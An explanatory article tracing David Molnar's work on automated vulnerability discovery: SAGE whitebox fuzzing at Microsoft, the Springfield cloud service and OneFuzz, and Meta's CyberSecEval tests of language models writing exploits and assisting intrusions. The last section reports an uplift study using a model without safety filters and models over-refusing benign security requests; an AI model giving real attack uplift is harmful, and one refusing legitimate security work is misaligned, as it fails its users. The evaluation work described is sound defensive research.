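# David Molnar's public case for automating software vulnerability discovery

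## How whitebox fuzzing works and what it found at Microsoft, 2006 to 2013

David Molnar is a computer security researcher who worked at Microsoft Research after earning a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, and later managed security engineering at Meta. He helped build SAGE (Scalable Automated Guided Execution), a Microsoft tool that searches programs for security flaws by analyzing their code. From 2010 on, he argued in papers, talks and interviews that machines should take over much of this search because too few experts can do it by hand.

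Many people built SAGE, and Patrice Godefroid of Microsoft Research worked out much of the underlying theory. In *Software Model Checking for Security*, the slides for a talk in Vienna, Godefroid (2012) credits most of the early development to Microsoft's Center for Software Excellence, where Michael Levin led the programming, and lists Molnar among the 2007 interns.

A vulnerability is a programming error that an attacker can use to make software do something it should not. Code that reads files offers many opportunities for such errors. To show a photograph, for example, a computer runs a parser, which decodes the bytes of the image file and builds data structures from them. If the parser copies in more data than fits in the memory it set aside for the image, the surplus overwrites neighbouring memory. This is a buffer overflow, and an attacker who picks the surplus bytes carefully may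 get the computer to run code hidden in the picture. The doctored picture is then an exploit, an input that uses the vulnerability for the attacker's purpose. Godefroid, Levin and Molnar open *SAGE*, their 2012 article for the magazine ACM Queue, with a faulty image parser of this kind and point out that Windows contained parsers for hundreds of file formats.

According to the same article, attackers at the time found such flaws mainly by reading the program's machine code or by fuzzing it. Software makers did both, and also ran static analysers, which scan code for suspicious patterns without executing it. Expert reading can find design errors that no automated tool can, but it is slow and expensive, as Godefroid (2020) observes in *Fuzzing*, and good specialists are in high demand.

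Blackbox fuzzing requires much less work from the tester. A script takes a valid file, called the seed input, overwrites some of its bytes at random and feeds the result to the program. It does this repeatedly while a monitor watches for crashes. Godefroid's sample script changes roughly one byte in a thousand at most. If it changed every byte, the parser would reject the file and most of the code would never run. The method is crude, but it had exposed thousands of security bugs, and Microsoft's development rules required it for every part of a product that accepts untrusted data.

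Its weakness shows up in a small function that the SAGE team used in several papers. The function takes a 32-bit number x, adds 3, and fails if the result is 13. Only x = 10 triggers the failure, so a randomly chosen x has a 1 in 2^32 chance of triggering it, or about 1 in 4.3 billion. Real parsers contain many checks like this one because file formats rely on exact markers and lengths.

### From one run to a new path

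Whitebox fuzzing gets to 10 by using the condition itself. It relies on symbolic execution, which means following a program with its input treated as unknowns and recording the conditions that the input must meet at each branch. Molnar, in *Whitebox Fuzzing*, a set of lecture slides, starts the example from a seed of x = 5. The whole cycle then goes as follows:

1. Run the program on the seed. The sum is 8, so the program takes the harmless branch.
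2. Record the condition that held at the branch, written in terms of the unknown input: x + 3 ≠ 13.
3. Negate it: x + 3 = 13.
4. Pass the new condition to a constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetical conditions or shows that there are none. It returns x = 10.
5. Run the program on 10 and watch what happens. The program fails, and the tester now has an input that reproduces the error.

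A run of a real program passes hundreds or thousands of branches that depend on the input. The fuzzer records the condition at each one, and together these conditions make up the path constraint. Every input that satisfies the constraint follows the same path through the code. To leave that path at a chosen branch, the fuzzer keeps all the conditions before the branch, negates the condition at the branch and drops everything after it. Without the earlier conditions, the new input might not reach the branch.

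The solver can't handle some conditions. Godefroid's Vienna slides give the example of a function that fails when x equals hash(y), where the hash scrambles y in a way that is impractical to write as a solvable formula. The fuzzer gets around this by using values from an actual run of the program. In the example, a run with x = 33 and y = 42 computes hash(42) as 567. The fuzzer substitutes 567 for hash(y), solves x = 567, leaves y at 42, and reaches the failure on the second run. This mixture of real and symbolic execution predates SAGE. Godefroid and two co-authors published it in 2005 as DART (Directed Automated Random Testing), and a Stanford group independently developed a closely related system. Both systems worked on small programs.

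### Many tests from one run

SAGE made the method work on programs the size of Excel, mainly by using a different search order. The 2012 article illustrates this order with a program that reads four bytes. The program compares them in turn with b, a, d and !, adds one to a counter for each match, and crashes if the counter reaches four. Only "bad!" crashes it, again one input in 2^32.

If the seed is "good", none of the four comparisons matches, so the path constraint has four conditions: the first byte is not "b", the second is not "a", the third is not "d", and the fourth is not "!". SAGE negates each condition separately and solves the resulting constraint, which gives four new inputs: "bood", "gaod", "godd" and "goo!". A standard depth-first search negates only the last condition and gets "goo!", while a breadth-first search negates only the first and gets "bood", so both get at most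 one new test from each symbolic execution.

The four new inputs are the first generation, hence the name generational search. SAGE runs all four, then repeats the procedure on each. Molnar's slides show one line of descent from "good" through "bood", "baod" and "badd" to "bad!", with one more correct byte in each generation. SAGE never backtracks above the branch where a new input left its parent, so the search visits each of the program's sixteen possible paths exactly once.

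Search order hardly matters in a program this small, but it matters a great deal when symbolic execution is slow. *Automated Whitebox Fuzz Testing* (Godefroid, Levin and Molnar, 2008) reports that a single symbolic execution of one media parser took 25 minutes 30 seconds on average, while testing a file took seconds. In a ten-hour generational search of that parser, six symbolic executions produced 1,253 tests, and fifteen of the resulting files crashed it. A depth-first search from the same seed spent 10 hours 27 minutes of its 10 hours 35 minutes on symbolic execution and generated 18 tests, none of which crashed the parser.

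SAGE then scores each new input by how much code it reaches that no earlier run had reached, and expands the highest-scoring input first.

The tool works on compiled machine code, so it needs neither the source code nor any knowledge of how a team builds its product. Molnar's slides sum up the advantage as "If you can run it, you can analyze it". The drawback, also given in the slides, is that machine code no longer shows the programmer's intent, such as the types of the data, and that operations on text are hard to recognise in it. *Theory Plus Practice in Computer Security*, the abstract of a talk by Molnar, describes a Linux counterpart called SmartFuzz, which he built at Berkeley with Xue Cong Li and David Wagner.

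*Billions and Billions of Constraints*, a 2013 study of SAGE in production by Bounimova, Godefroid and Molnar, describes a single run on a large Office application, which executed about 1.46 billion instructions while reading a 47-kilobyte file. SAGE extracted 25,958 constraints after discarding some 438,000 others as repeats or as excess from branches it had already varied many times. The solver could satisfy 2,980 of them, about 11 percent, and each of those became a new test, whereas a standard search would have produced one test at most. The other 22,978 constraints had no solution, which is normal for long paths because a condition late in the run has to be compatible with everything before it. Symbolic execution took about 46 minutes and solving about 16.

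### What SAGE found

Nearly all the evidence on SAGE's results comes from its builders, who were testing their own company's products. Outsiders can follow the method but cannot check the bug totals, which Microsoft kept confidential.

The best-documented case is a flaw in the Windows code for animated cursors. An animated-cursor file contains a header record marked "anih", and the code did not properly check the record's length. An earlier patch had added a check for only the first such record in a file, so a second one could still corrupt memory. Alexander Sotirov of the firm Determina reported this to Microsoft in December 2006, and Microsoft issued an emergency patch on 3 April 2007. The CERT Coordination Center (2007) had already warned, in *Microsoft Windows animated cursor stack buffer overflow*, that a web page or an email could trigger the flaw and that attackers were exploiting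 it.

Microsoft had fuzzed this code extensively and missed the error. In a post-mortem quoted in eWeek's *Lets Get Fuzzing*, Michael Howard, one of the company's authorities on secure development, explained that this happened because none of the template files had a second "anih" record. Random changes were very unlikely to create one, since they would have had to produce four particular bytes at once.

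Godefroid and colleagues gave SAGE an arbitrarily chosen valid cursor file with a single "anih" record and a small test program that called the Windows parser. The first run passed 341 branches that depended on the input. After 7,706 test cases and 7 hours 36 minutes on one processor core, SAGE produced a file that crashed the parser. Without any description of the format, SAGE had changed a "LIST" marker into a second "anih".

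This is strong evidence that the method reaches flaws that random mutation misses. It is weaker evidence that the method can discover unknown flaws, because Sotirov had already found this one and the researchers knew which parser was worth testing. Whitebox fuzzing was also not the only tool that could have found it. Once the flaw was public, the firm Beyond Security wrote a description of the cursor format for its own fuzzer, which quickly found the error, according to eWeek. But someone had to write that description, and it is useful for only one format.

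SAGE also found more than thirty previously unreported bugs in shipped Windows applications, according to the 2008 paper. Two were in a compressed-file parser that testers had already fuzzed heavily, and the product team fixed both within a week. In an Office 2007 application, 43 of 4,548 generated files caused crashes, but the crashes the researchers had investigated were null-pointer errors, which are usually harder to exploit than overflows. In their slides for *Automated Whitebox Fuzz Testing*, Godefroid, Levin and Molnar showed that SAGE could start from a file of 100 zero bytes, build up the markers of a media format piece by piece, and reach a crash in the tenth generation. Starting from a valid file, it reached the same bug in three generations.

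Molnar and his colleagues most often cited the finding that SAGE caught roughly one third of all the bugs that file fuzzing uncovered during the development of Windows 7. SAGE usually ran last, after static analysis and blackbox fuzzing, so these were bugs the other tools had missed. Godefroid adds in his Vienna slides that SAGE ran on only about two thirds of the applications. He adjusts for this and puts its share at about one half, which assumes that the remaining applications had bugs in similar proportion.

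SAGE's third of the bugs is impressive because SAGE ran last, after the easy bugs had been found. But the figure doesn't show how many of the earlier bugs SAGE would have found by itself, or how many more the blackbox fuzzers would have found with the same additional machine time. It also includes bugs that can't be exploited. As a measure of outcome, Godefroid reports that fewer than five security bulletins had concerned the Windows 7 parsers that SAGE had cleaned, as of February 2012. He also suspects that many attackers had moved on to easier targets such as Adobe's software, which would lower that number too.

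By 2013 SAGE was running on about 200 machines every day. Bounimova and colleagues report over 500 machine-years of use since 2007 across hundreds of applications, and 3.4 billion constraints solved since June 2010. In about 90 percent of symbolic executions, the average constraint took a tenth of a second or less to solve. One chart covers roughly 200 programs over 23 days. New kinds of crash were most frequent in the first few days, but further peaks came on days 13 and 21, so long runs were still finding new problems. The chart omits absolute numbers because Bounimova and colleagues could not disclose them. They also say that these were production runs, not controlled experiments. Other teams chose the programs, the settings and the length of each run, so the study is good evidence that whitebox fuzzing could operate at this scale but gives little basis for comparing it with other methods.

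Keeping whitebox fuzzing running took a lot of human work. In one session, 62 percent of 300 runs had symbolic execution failures, which the team traced to a compiler change. After a fix, the rate fell to 11 percent. People still had to find the right settings for each new program by hand, a task that Molnar's later cloud service would have to handle.

### Limits that the authors conceded

In theory, the method could prove a program free of the errors it checks for by trying every path, but in practice there are far too many. Four comparisons already give sixteen paths, and Godefroid calculates that there are 2^8000 possible 1,000-byte inputs to the Windows 7 image parser. Reasoning symbolically about whole classes of input shrinks the problem, but the search on a large program still stops long before it has covered every path. One of SAGE's shortcuts, a cap on how often it varies the same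 branch, keeps the search moving but can also cause it to miss bugs.

SAGE's reasoning was also imprecise. It did not model every processor instruction, and in the 2008 experiments it replaced multiplication, division and similar operations with the concrete values from the run. As a result, a new input often took a different path from the one the solver had predicted. Godefroid and colleagues frequently saw this in over 60 percent of cases. The search could tolerate it because an input that reached no new code dropped to the bottom of the list. Results also depended on the starting file. In tests of two media parsers, no single file led to all the bugs, though Godefroid and colleagues warn that two programs are a small sample.

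A fuzzer can find a bug only if the bug produces some visible sign. SAGE looked mainly for crashes and memory errors, along with symptoms such as extreme memory use. It would miss a bug that showed one customer's records to another without stopping the program. It could also miss memory errors. SAGE's first run on an image parser produced no crashes, but another internal tool, run on the same test files, found that the parser was using values it had never set. Testers later turned that bug into a reproducible crash.

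SAGE's success at finding bugs made triage a problem. Triage means sorting reported bugs into real and false, serious and minor, new and duplicate. False alarms were rare because every report came with an input that made the program fail, but duplicates were common. In the 2008 experiments, SAGE sorted 357 crashing files for one parser into 12 groups, using a fingerprint of where in the code each crash occurred. The authors note that one underlying error can produce several fingerprints. In the production system of 2013, software first removed duplicates and known bugs, then people reviewed and filed the rest.

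The 2012 article recommends combining whitebox fuzzing with blackbox, or random, fuzzing: "In practice, use both." Blackbox fuzzing runs many more tests in the same time and will probably find bugs straight away in a program that nobody has fuzzed before. The article therefore suggests starting there and adding whitebox fuzzing, or a hand-written description of the file format, once the easy bugs are gone. Coverage-guided fuzzing, which AFL (American Fuzzy Lop) later made popular, mutates inputs at random and keeps those that reach new code. Like SAGE, it uses coverage to guide testing, but it doesn't need a solver. Godefroid's 2020 review credits it with finding many bugs that pure blackbox fuzzing had missed, but still rates hand-written grammars as usually the most effective approach for highly structured inputs such as JavaScript programs.

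## The argument for automated security testing as a cloud service, 2010 to 2020

SAGE ran in Microsoft's own labs, and outsiders could read about it but not use it. In March 2010, Godefroid and Molnar predicted in *Fuzzing in The Cloud (Position Statement)* that "fuzzing in the cloud will revolutionize security testing". The cloud here means computing power that customers rent in a provider's data centres and use over the internet.

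Candea and colleagues had the same idea that year. Their paper, *Automated Software Testing as a Service (TaaS)*, proposed three such services: a public body to certify software, a "home edition" for consumers who want to check a program before installing it, and a "programmer's sidekick" for developers. None would need human work from the customer or the provider.

Around 2013 Molnar decided that Microsoft could offer SAGE to customers through Azure, the company's cloud, according to Business Insider's *Microsoft is giving its top scientists a new opportunity* (2016). He pitched the plan to an internal panel that worked much like a venture capital firm, and later called the process "so much more complicated than writing a research paper". A private preview began in 2015. In September 2016 Microsoft announced the service as Project Springfield, with Molnar as leader and Godefroid as chief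 scientist. The company renamed it Microsoft Security Risk Detection in May 2017 and made it generally available that summer.

In *Microsoft Security Risk Detection*, Batongbacal and Medhi describe how a customer used the service. The customer logged in to a website and received a virtual machine (a simulated computer in the data centre). The customer then installed the program to be tested on it, along with some seed files and a "test driver", a small program that makes the software open a file. Several fuzzers, including SAGE, then ran continuously. The website listed each flaw as it turned up, with a file that reproduced it, and the customer could fix the code and test again.

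Molnar and his colleagues made the case for this service piecemeal, in papers, talks and interviews. Put together, it has five premises:

1. A flaw that someone finds after release is very costly.
2. Security experts are scarce, while the amount of software keeps growing.
3. Machines can do part of the experts' reasoning.
4. The cloud supplies computing power and expertise on demand.
5. A tool that works on compiled programs lets buyers check code they did not write.

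If all five hold, most companies should hand much of the search for flaws to an automated service.

### What a late bug costs

The 2012 article by Godefroid and colleagues contains the best-known version of the cost argument. Every month Microsoft sends security fixes to its users. Suppose that installing them costs each user a tenth of a cent in electricity and lost working time. With a billion users, the total is

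$0.001 × 1,000,000,000 = $1,000,000.

This is where the phrase "million-dollar bugs" comes from, and Molnar was still using it in the abstract of a 2018 conference talk. The tenth of a cent is an assumption chosen to show how small costs add up, and users bear that cost, not Microsoft. Bounimova and colleagues, in slides for their study of SAGE in production, instead put the cost to Microsoft at about $1 million per bug. By the 2016 launch, the researchers were telling customers that deploying a patch for widely used software can cost "as much as" $1 million. The $1 million figure has therefore referred to three different costs, and none of these sources shows how anyone measured it.

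A figure of that size is believable for Windows, but it does not carry over to a small company. By the same calculation, a program with 10,000 users would cost those users $10 in total. A small company has to worry about the attack or the breakdown itself. The launch announcement gives the example of Deschutes Brewery, a craft brewer in Oregon, which was overhauling its analytics software with help from OSIsoft. OSIsoft tested the new system with Springfield, and its employee Bryan Owen said that the brewery loses the batch of beer if the software fails.

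Most hidden bugs also never cost anyone a patch, because nobody outside finds them. A data scientist at Microsoft allowed for this in Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve*, an undated analysis of when a company should stop fuzzing. Let X be the cost of one test, ΔN the number of tests needed to find the next bug, and Y the cost of handling that bug. Let T be the cost of responding to a vulnerability after release, and q the chance that a response will be necessary. Fuzzing then pays for itself as long as

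X·ΔN + Y < q·T.

If T is $1 million and q is one in ten, the next bug is worth $100,000 of effort. The analyst says a security person should insist on setting q at 100 percent, but concedes that the true figure may be lower. The cost premise still holds for any product with many users, but "million-dollar bug" describes the upper limit for a typical case.

### Too few experts

Allison Linn wrote in Microsoft's launch announcement that attacks were rising while the supply of security engineers stayed flat, but she gave no figures for either. Gavin Thomas, a manager at Microsoft's Security Response Center, told her that most companies may have no security engineer and "wouldn't even know what a fuzzer is".

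Molnar stressed the growth of software more than the growth of attacks. In Microsoft's *AI for security* (2017), he said that companies had traditionally hired experts to do fuzz testing, if they did it at all, but now created and used so much software that it was hard to keep up. His examples were world-leading beer and ice cream companies that depend on new programs but have no staff to test them.

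Josh Zelonis, an analyst at Forrester Research, doubted that automation would relieve this shortage. When a fuzzer reports a failure, somebody must work out what caused it and whether an attacker could exploit it. Zelonis told Zurier (2016), in *Microsoft Launches Cloud-Based Fuzzing*, that without a highly skilled person to do this, a development team "just has an unprioritized list of bugs". He expected most customers to be mature development shops, which need the help least.

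Molnar's team had a partial answer. The patent application *Cloud Architecture for Automated Testing* (Blum, Godefroid and Molnar, 2018) describes giving the customer a prioritized list of issues with an estimate of what caused each one. John Heasman, who ran software security at DocuSign, an electronic-signature company that tried the service, said that it almost never returned false positives. That saved his team time, since an expert has to look at every false alarm. But a real crash may pose no security risk, and neither the patent application nor Heasman's account shows how well the ranking separated dangerous flaws from trivial ones. The customer also had to write the test driver and choose the seed files, which takes some knowledge of what a fuzzer needs. The service reduced the expert work per program, which is enough to support the shortage argument, but the claim that a company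 could do without expertise altogether was weaker.

### Which part of the reasoning machines took over

Molnar stated the automation premise most directly in the 2017 release. He said the service used AI to "automate the same reasoning process that you or I would use" to look for a bug, and then scaled it up in the cloud. By AI he meant symbolic execution and constraint solving. In its announcements, Microsoft describes this as asking "what if" questions about a program, such as what would happen if a length field were larger or a marker appeared twice.

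Molnar used several analogies to explain how the service differed from ordinary fuzzing. In SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Unveils Cloud-based Fuzz Testing Service*, he compared a software failure to a road crash. Someone who sees only the wreck doesn't know why it happened, but Springfield could examine how the program worked before the crash. In Petri's *Microsoft Security Risk Detection is Ready for Customers* (2017), he called the service a "super debugger" that let engineers step back through a run to where it went wrong. His added claim that it "reads the mind and sees into the soul of the running program" was salesmanship; the 2012 article concedes that the tool's picture of a running program was often imprecise.

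Molnar presented automation as an aid to people. In the abstract for *As We May Code*, a talk he gave in January 2017 at the Enigma security conference in Oakland, Molnar (2017) writes that new techniques "augment our human abilities" with automated reasoning, which can reach a decision within seconds and applies to many kinds of problem. He also mentions the specialized talent that a cloud service combines with its data and computers, so experts still have a role, working for many customers at once. Later that year he described the service as an additional helper for developers. He did not propose replacing security researchers in any of these statements.

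Godefroid's work on the animated-cursor parser shows how much human help the most ambitious form of this reasoning required. In *Fuzzing @ Microsoft*, a set of talk slides, Godefroid (2019) reports a 2015 proof that the parser contained no buffer overflow an attacker could control, once the researchers had fixed a few bugs. SAGE explored the paths exhaustively, but people had to set limits on the loops by hand and guide the tool in summarising five pieces of the code, even though the core of the parser was only 47 functions.

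The harder challenge to this premise came from coverage-guided fuzzing, a simpler technique that does not use a constraint solver. In December 2016, two months after Springfield's launch, Google opened a trial of OSS-Fuzz, a free service that uses this technique to test open-source software continuously. Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) reported in *OSS-Fuzz* that by May 2017 the service had found over 1,000 bugs in 47 projects, including 264 potential security vulnerabilities. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery*, put the total by 2020 at about 11,000 bugs in open-source projects, with about 16,000 more in Google's Chrome browser. Nobody outside Microsoft can compare these numbers with SAGE's, because Microsoft kept its totals confidential. But OSS-Fuzz's results show that a fuzzer could find a great many bugs without the constraint solving Molnar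 advertised.

Godefroid replies indirectly in his 2019 slides. He lists coverage-guided fuzzing among the "approximations and variants" of whitebox fuzzing, and points out that all the top finalists in the Cyber Grand Challenge, a US government contest for automated hacking systems, used whitebox methods. The classification favors his own invention. The contest is better evidence, since those teams could have done without a solver if simpler fuzzers had been enough. Springfield also ran several fuzzers side by side, as recommended in the 2012 article.

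The two services also had different customers. OSS-Fuzz at first accepted only open-source projects with many users or a critical role in the internet's infrastructure, while Springfield was open to anyone who would pay. In SecurityWeek's *Google Launches OSS-Fuzz Open Source Fuzzing Service*, Robin Wood, an independent security tester, said he would like to see a "fuzz-off" between them and would run his software through both if given the chance.

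### Computing power on demand

Godefroid's slides list three reasons to fuzz in the cloud. It is faster to adopt because the customer doesn't have to build a lab. It is cheaper because customers share the development costs and pay only for what they use. It is better because a provider that tests many programs can use what it learns from all of them to improve its tools, and can add machines when a job needs them. Bryan Owen of OSIsoft described the savings from a buyer's point of view: "we don't have to budget for computing resources or staff resources".

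His colleague Zdenek Ryska gave the most striking endorsement at the launch. He said he could spend four or five days writing test definitions for OSIsoft's existing fuzzer and get no results. He said Springfield produced reports within two days, while the other tool had run for three weeks and found nothing. This was a customer testimonial, and Ryska did not say how many machines each tool used, whether they started from the same files, or how serious the reported bugs were. His account is reasonable evidence that Springfield was easier to set up, but it only weakly supports the claim that Springfield had a better search method. Petri reported that over 11,000 potential testers signed up in the week of the launch, which shows interest in Springfield but not how well it worked.

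Marcel Böhme of Monash University and Brandon Falk of Gamozo Labs fuzzed nearly 300 open-source programs with two coverage-guided fuzzers, AFL and LibFuzzer, and recorded when each bug or new piece of code turned up. They found that a fuzzer running on twice as many machines finds the same bugs in half the time, but that finding more bugs in the same time takes far more machines. If each further bug requires doubling the machines, five more bugs take 32 times as many machines, and ten more take 1,024 times as many. The fuzzer soon finds the bugs that many inputs trigger, leaving those that hardly any input triggers.

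Böhme and Falk simulated thousands of machines by dividing the times from recorded runs, treating a run on two machines as the same run at double speed with no loss from coordination. Real clusters lose some time to coordination, so they would need more machine time than the simulation suggests. The pattern held across their benchmarks, though more loosely for some programs.

This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to find every bug in a program by renting more computers. It matters much less for what Molnar was offering, because his complaint was that most software got no such testing at all, and covering ten times as many programs takes roughly ten times as many machines. The result also describes a fuzzer that stays the same. *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* argues that the chance of finding a bug depends more on the fuzzer than on the product, so twelve different fuzzers running for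 a month should beat one running for a year. Springfield's mix of fuzzers fits that advice. Programmers also introduce new bugs as they change software. Google's example was a memory error in FreeType, a library that displays text on over a billion devices. OSS-Fuzz found the error a few hours after a programmer introduced it, and the maintainer fixed it the same day.

Böhme does not oppose fuzzing at scale. A talk announcement from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics credits him with Entropic, a fuzzer that powers the large continuous fuzzing platforms at Google and Microsoft.

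### Testing other people's code, and trusting the host

Because SAGE worked on machine code, a customer could test a program without its source code. SecurityWeek listed uses for software written in-house, software acquired with another company, and products a company was considering buying. Molnar's Enigma abstract similarly lists "code we build, code we buy, or code we transform". DocuSign used the service to test bought and licensed software that would handle documents uploaded by strangers, any of which might contain an attack.

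A buyer who finds a flaw this way usually can't fix it, and has to persuade the vendor to do so or buy something else. Still, knowing about the flaw before signing a contract is valuable, and a service that needs the source code can't provide that knowledge for closed-source products.

The arrangement requires the customer to trust Microsoft. Petri reports that Molnar answered this concern by saying the service needed no source code and was therefore safe to use from a public cloud. Withholding source code removes only part of the risk, because attackers routinely find flaws by reading machine code, which makes a compiled program sensitive too. The test results are even more sensitive, because they list unrepaired flaws with an input that triggers each one.

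The patent application describes running each customer's tests in a lab cut off from the internet and from the rest of the service, with results leaving only through a guarded relay machine. Blum and colleagues explain this mainly as protection for Microsoft, which was running unknown programs that might contain malware. The isolation would also have kept outsiders away from a customer's tests, but it could not protect the customer from Microsoft itself, which stored the results. Trusting Microsoft with those results was probably a small additional step for a company that already kept its data in Azure, but a direct competitor had more reason to hesitate.

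### Who gains more, defenders or attackers

When Springfield launched, Peter Lee, the Microsoft vice president in charge of the group that developed it, said that with cloud-based tools, "finally, the good guys have an advantage". Defenders normally struggle, he said, because attackers have the tools, expertise and financial incentive to exploit flaws faster than defenders can find them.

Molnar's own recorded remarks about attackers are narrower. Petri, paraphrasing him in an interview, contrasts the service's constraint solving with the "brute force, randomized attacks" that hackers typically use, and describes those attacks as far less efficient. The comparison covers the methods in use at the time and does not imply that attackers would stay behind, and Molnar and his colleagues had been publishing the constraint-solving method since 2008.

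*Equation of a Fuzzing Curve*, which came from inside Lee's own company, gives a reason to doubt him. A vendor that watches its costs stops fuzzing when the next bug costs more to find than it is expected to save. An attacker with government money and a political aim can continue past that point. The analyst concludes that, other things being equal, such groups will out-fuzz the vendors, and that vendors should keep fuzzing mainly to raise the cost of entry for new attackers.

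Böhme and Falk's result softens this somewhat. Once a vendor has fixed everything its fuzzer can find, an attacker with the same fuzzer needs exponentially more computing power to find anything new. The vendor keeps this advantage only as long as the attacker has no better fuzzer, and only if users install the fixes.

### Why Microsoft closed the service

Microsoft discontinued Security Risk Detection on 25 June 2020. The company said the industry was moving from audits by professional testers, done as a final check before release, to automated tests that developers run themselves. It cited a 2020 survey of C++ programmers in which 37 percent combined fuzzing with sanitizers, checks that a compiler builds into a program to catch memory errors as they happen.

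Practitioners had anticipated the difficulty. VDA Labs' 2020 slide deck, *using next generation fuzzing*, describes the technical weaknesses of guided fuzzers and then a bigger problem, which was that development teams had not added fuzzing to the automated pipeline that builds and tests each new version of their software. Molnar's team had been working on this. His 2018 talk, listed on Microsoft's video site, was about starting security tests and filing the resulting bugs from within the company's development tools.

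Meanwhile the technique had become easier. When Microsoft announced OneFuzz, the replacement, in September 2020, it credited advances that Google had pioneered in open-source compilers. Engineers used to attach separate tools to a finished program to detect crashes, track coverage and feed in test files, "at great expense". A compiler could now build these functions into the test program. Microsoft's list of older tools included iDNA, the tracing system that SAGE depended on.

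OneFuzz was free, and customers ran it themselves on Azure. A developer could start a few virtual machines or thousands of cores with one command, and OneFuzz automatically removed duplicate reports. Teams working on Windows and the Edge browser already used it. Because customers controlled the installation, they no longer had to hand their programs and results to a Microsoft testing team, although they still relied on Microsoft's data centres.

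The public version of OneFuzz lasted three years. On 31 August 2023, its developers announced that they would archive the project. In a notice preserved in a copy of Microsoft's *OneFuzz* (2020), they wrote that the tool had become "a significant internal platform" and that their team was too small to serve both Microsoft and the public. Microsoft continued fuzzing on a large scale, but its customers again had no access to the service.

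The closure was a failure of the product. Microsoft did not say in its explanation how many customers it had or what they paid, so weak sales may have mattered more than the change in the industry. The result is mixed for the argument. Microsoft kept the automation and the rented computing power, and it justified OneFuzz by the same shortage of specialists. Fuzzing had required dedicated security teams, and handing it to developers would free those teams for other work. But Microsoft gave up the idea that customers should buy this expertise from a central service, and it no longer presented whitebox reasoning as the main attraction. Software buyers lost the most, because fuzzing that starts in the compiler needs the source code. A company in DocuSign's position, with only a vendor's finished program, could not use the new method to check it.

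## Tests of language models as hackers at Meta, 2024

Molnar's speaker biography for the RSA Conference, a large annual security industry event, describes his work at Meta as AI and automation that prevents security problems at scale. He had described Springfield in much the same way, but its AI was a constraint solver. At Meta he joined teams that tested large language models, which are trained on text and code and can read, write and reason about programs.

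Molnar appears to have given no talk and published no article of his own on AI and security in 2025 or 2026, but his name is on two papers from 2025. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Meta uses to stop AI agents from obeying malicious instructions or writing unsafe code. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) tests models on defenders' daily work and lists Molnar as a core contributor.

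The tests of models as hackers come from two earlier papers, each with thirteen authors. *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) lists seven equal primary authors, and Molnar is not one of them. He is the fourth author of its sequel, published in summer 2024. Neither paper attributes any view to him individually, so their conclusions belong to the teams.

Meta had started the CyberSecEval series in December 2023. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) calls it the longest-running set of cybersecurity tests for language models. The original version tested whether models suggest insecure code and whether they agree to help with attacks. In April 2024 the team added a test of whether models can write exploits, partly because of the shortage of security experts that had also been part of the case for Springfield. They recognized that a model with this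 ability would help attackers as well as defenders.

### Small programs with a planted flaw

The team wrote generators that produce small programs, typically about 100 lines long, along with an input that solves each one. The model sees the program but not the solution, and has to produce an input that works. Because the programs are random, a model can't have memorized the answers from its training data, and the hidden solution guarantees that the puzzle is solvable. There are four kinds of test:

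| Test | What the model's input must do | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| String conditions (C, Python, JavaScript) | Satisfy all the conditions the program checks | Share of conditions met, with 1 for a full solution |
| SQL injection (Python) | Alter a database query so that it changes a stored value | 1 or 0 |
| Basic buffer overflow (C) | Overrun a buffer and set a nearby number to a required value | 0.5 for a partial success, 1 for the right value |
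| Varied memory errors (C and C++) | Exploit one of several kinds of memory flaw, some in hand-written programs | 1 or 0 |

The string tests closely resemble the problems that SAGE passed to its solver, though Bhatt and colleagues don't compare their puzzles with whitebox fuzzing. One published example has twenty conditions, which include that the string must be 20 characters long, contain 12 capitals, 7 lowercase letters, one digit, 4 vowels and 15 consonants, and use exactly 17 different characters. The program adds a point for each condition met, much as the SAGE team's four-byte example counted the letters that matched "bad!".

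SAGE's solver received its conditions ready-made, whereas the model had to work them out from the source code and then satisfy them. A solver would probably satisfy the twenty conditions quickly once someone had translated them into formulas, but that translation is often the hard part. SAGE could also learn from running each new input, while the model had to answer from the prompt alone. The team did not run a solver or a fuzzer on the same puzzles, so the scores don't show whether models were better or worse than the older tools.

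SAGE was not built to find SQL injection, in which an attacker enters text that a program inserts into a database query, changing what the query does. SAGE relied on crashes, but a program may keep running normally after an injection. A language model that can analyze both Python and SQL could in principle detect such a flaw by reading the code.

Most of the models tested in 2024 scored 0 on every SQL injection puzzle, though OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 20 percent. Most also scored 0 on buffer overflows. GPT-4, Llama 3 70B and CodeLlama 70B, all large models with strong general coding ability, had the best overall results. ("70B" means 70 billion parameters, the values a model learns in training.) Bhatt and colleagues concluded that models had "a ways to go" before performing well and were unlikely to disrupt attack or defense in their present state. They expected models to get better at exploitation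 as they got better at coding.

The zeros are more informative than the partial scores. In the twenty-condition example, the string "Password1" meets fourteen conditions and would score 0.7, although it is far from a solution. Almost any string satisfies many of the conditions, such as containing a letter or not being a palindrome. On the string tests, which give partial credit unlike the SQL tests, a model could therefore have a respectable average without ever solving a puzzle.

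Developers train models to refuse help with attacks, and a model may then refuse legitimate security questions that sound similar. Bhatt and colleagues also measured how often this happens, using a set of harmless but suspicious-looking requests. Several models refused fewer than 15 percent of them, while CodeLlama 70B refused 70 percent, which would make it of little use to a security team however well it understood code.

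### Llama 3 as an assistant and as a lone attacker

In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) moved from puzzles to hacking exercises on whole computers. They wanted to know how much Llama 3 405B, the largest model in Meta's new release, would help an attacker.

Sixty-two Meta employees took part in the study, half of them experienced in offensive security and half technical staff without that experience. Each person had an hour to break into a practice machine using only a search engine, then an hour on a different machine with the search engine and a version of the model without safety filters. Both machines came from Hack The Box, a training service, and were rated easy. The task had four phases: scanning the target, identifying a weakness, exploiting it, and gaining full control. Reviewers checked the participants' terminal records to confirm which phases each person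 had completed.

The novices completed 39 phases with the model and 32 without it, an increase of 22 percent. On phases they reached in both hours, they were also about nine minutes faster per phase with the model. But the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.34), which means a gap at least this large would appear by chance about a third of the time if the model made no difference. The experts completed 6 percent fewer phases with the model (p = 0.75). No novice gained full control of a machine in either hour.

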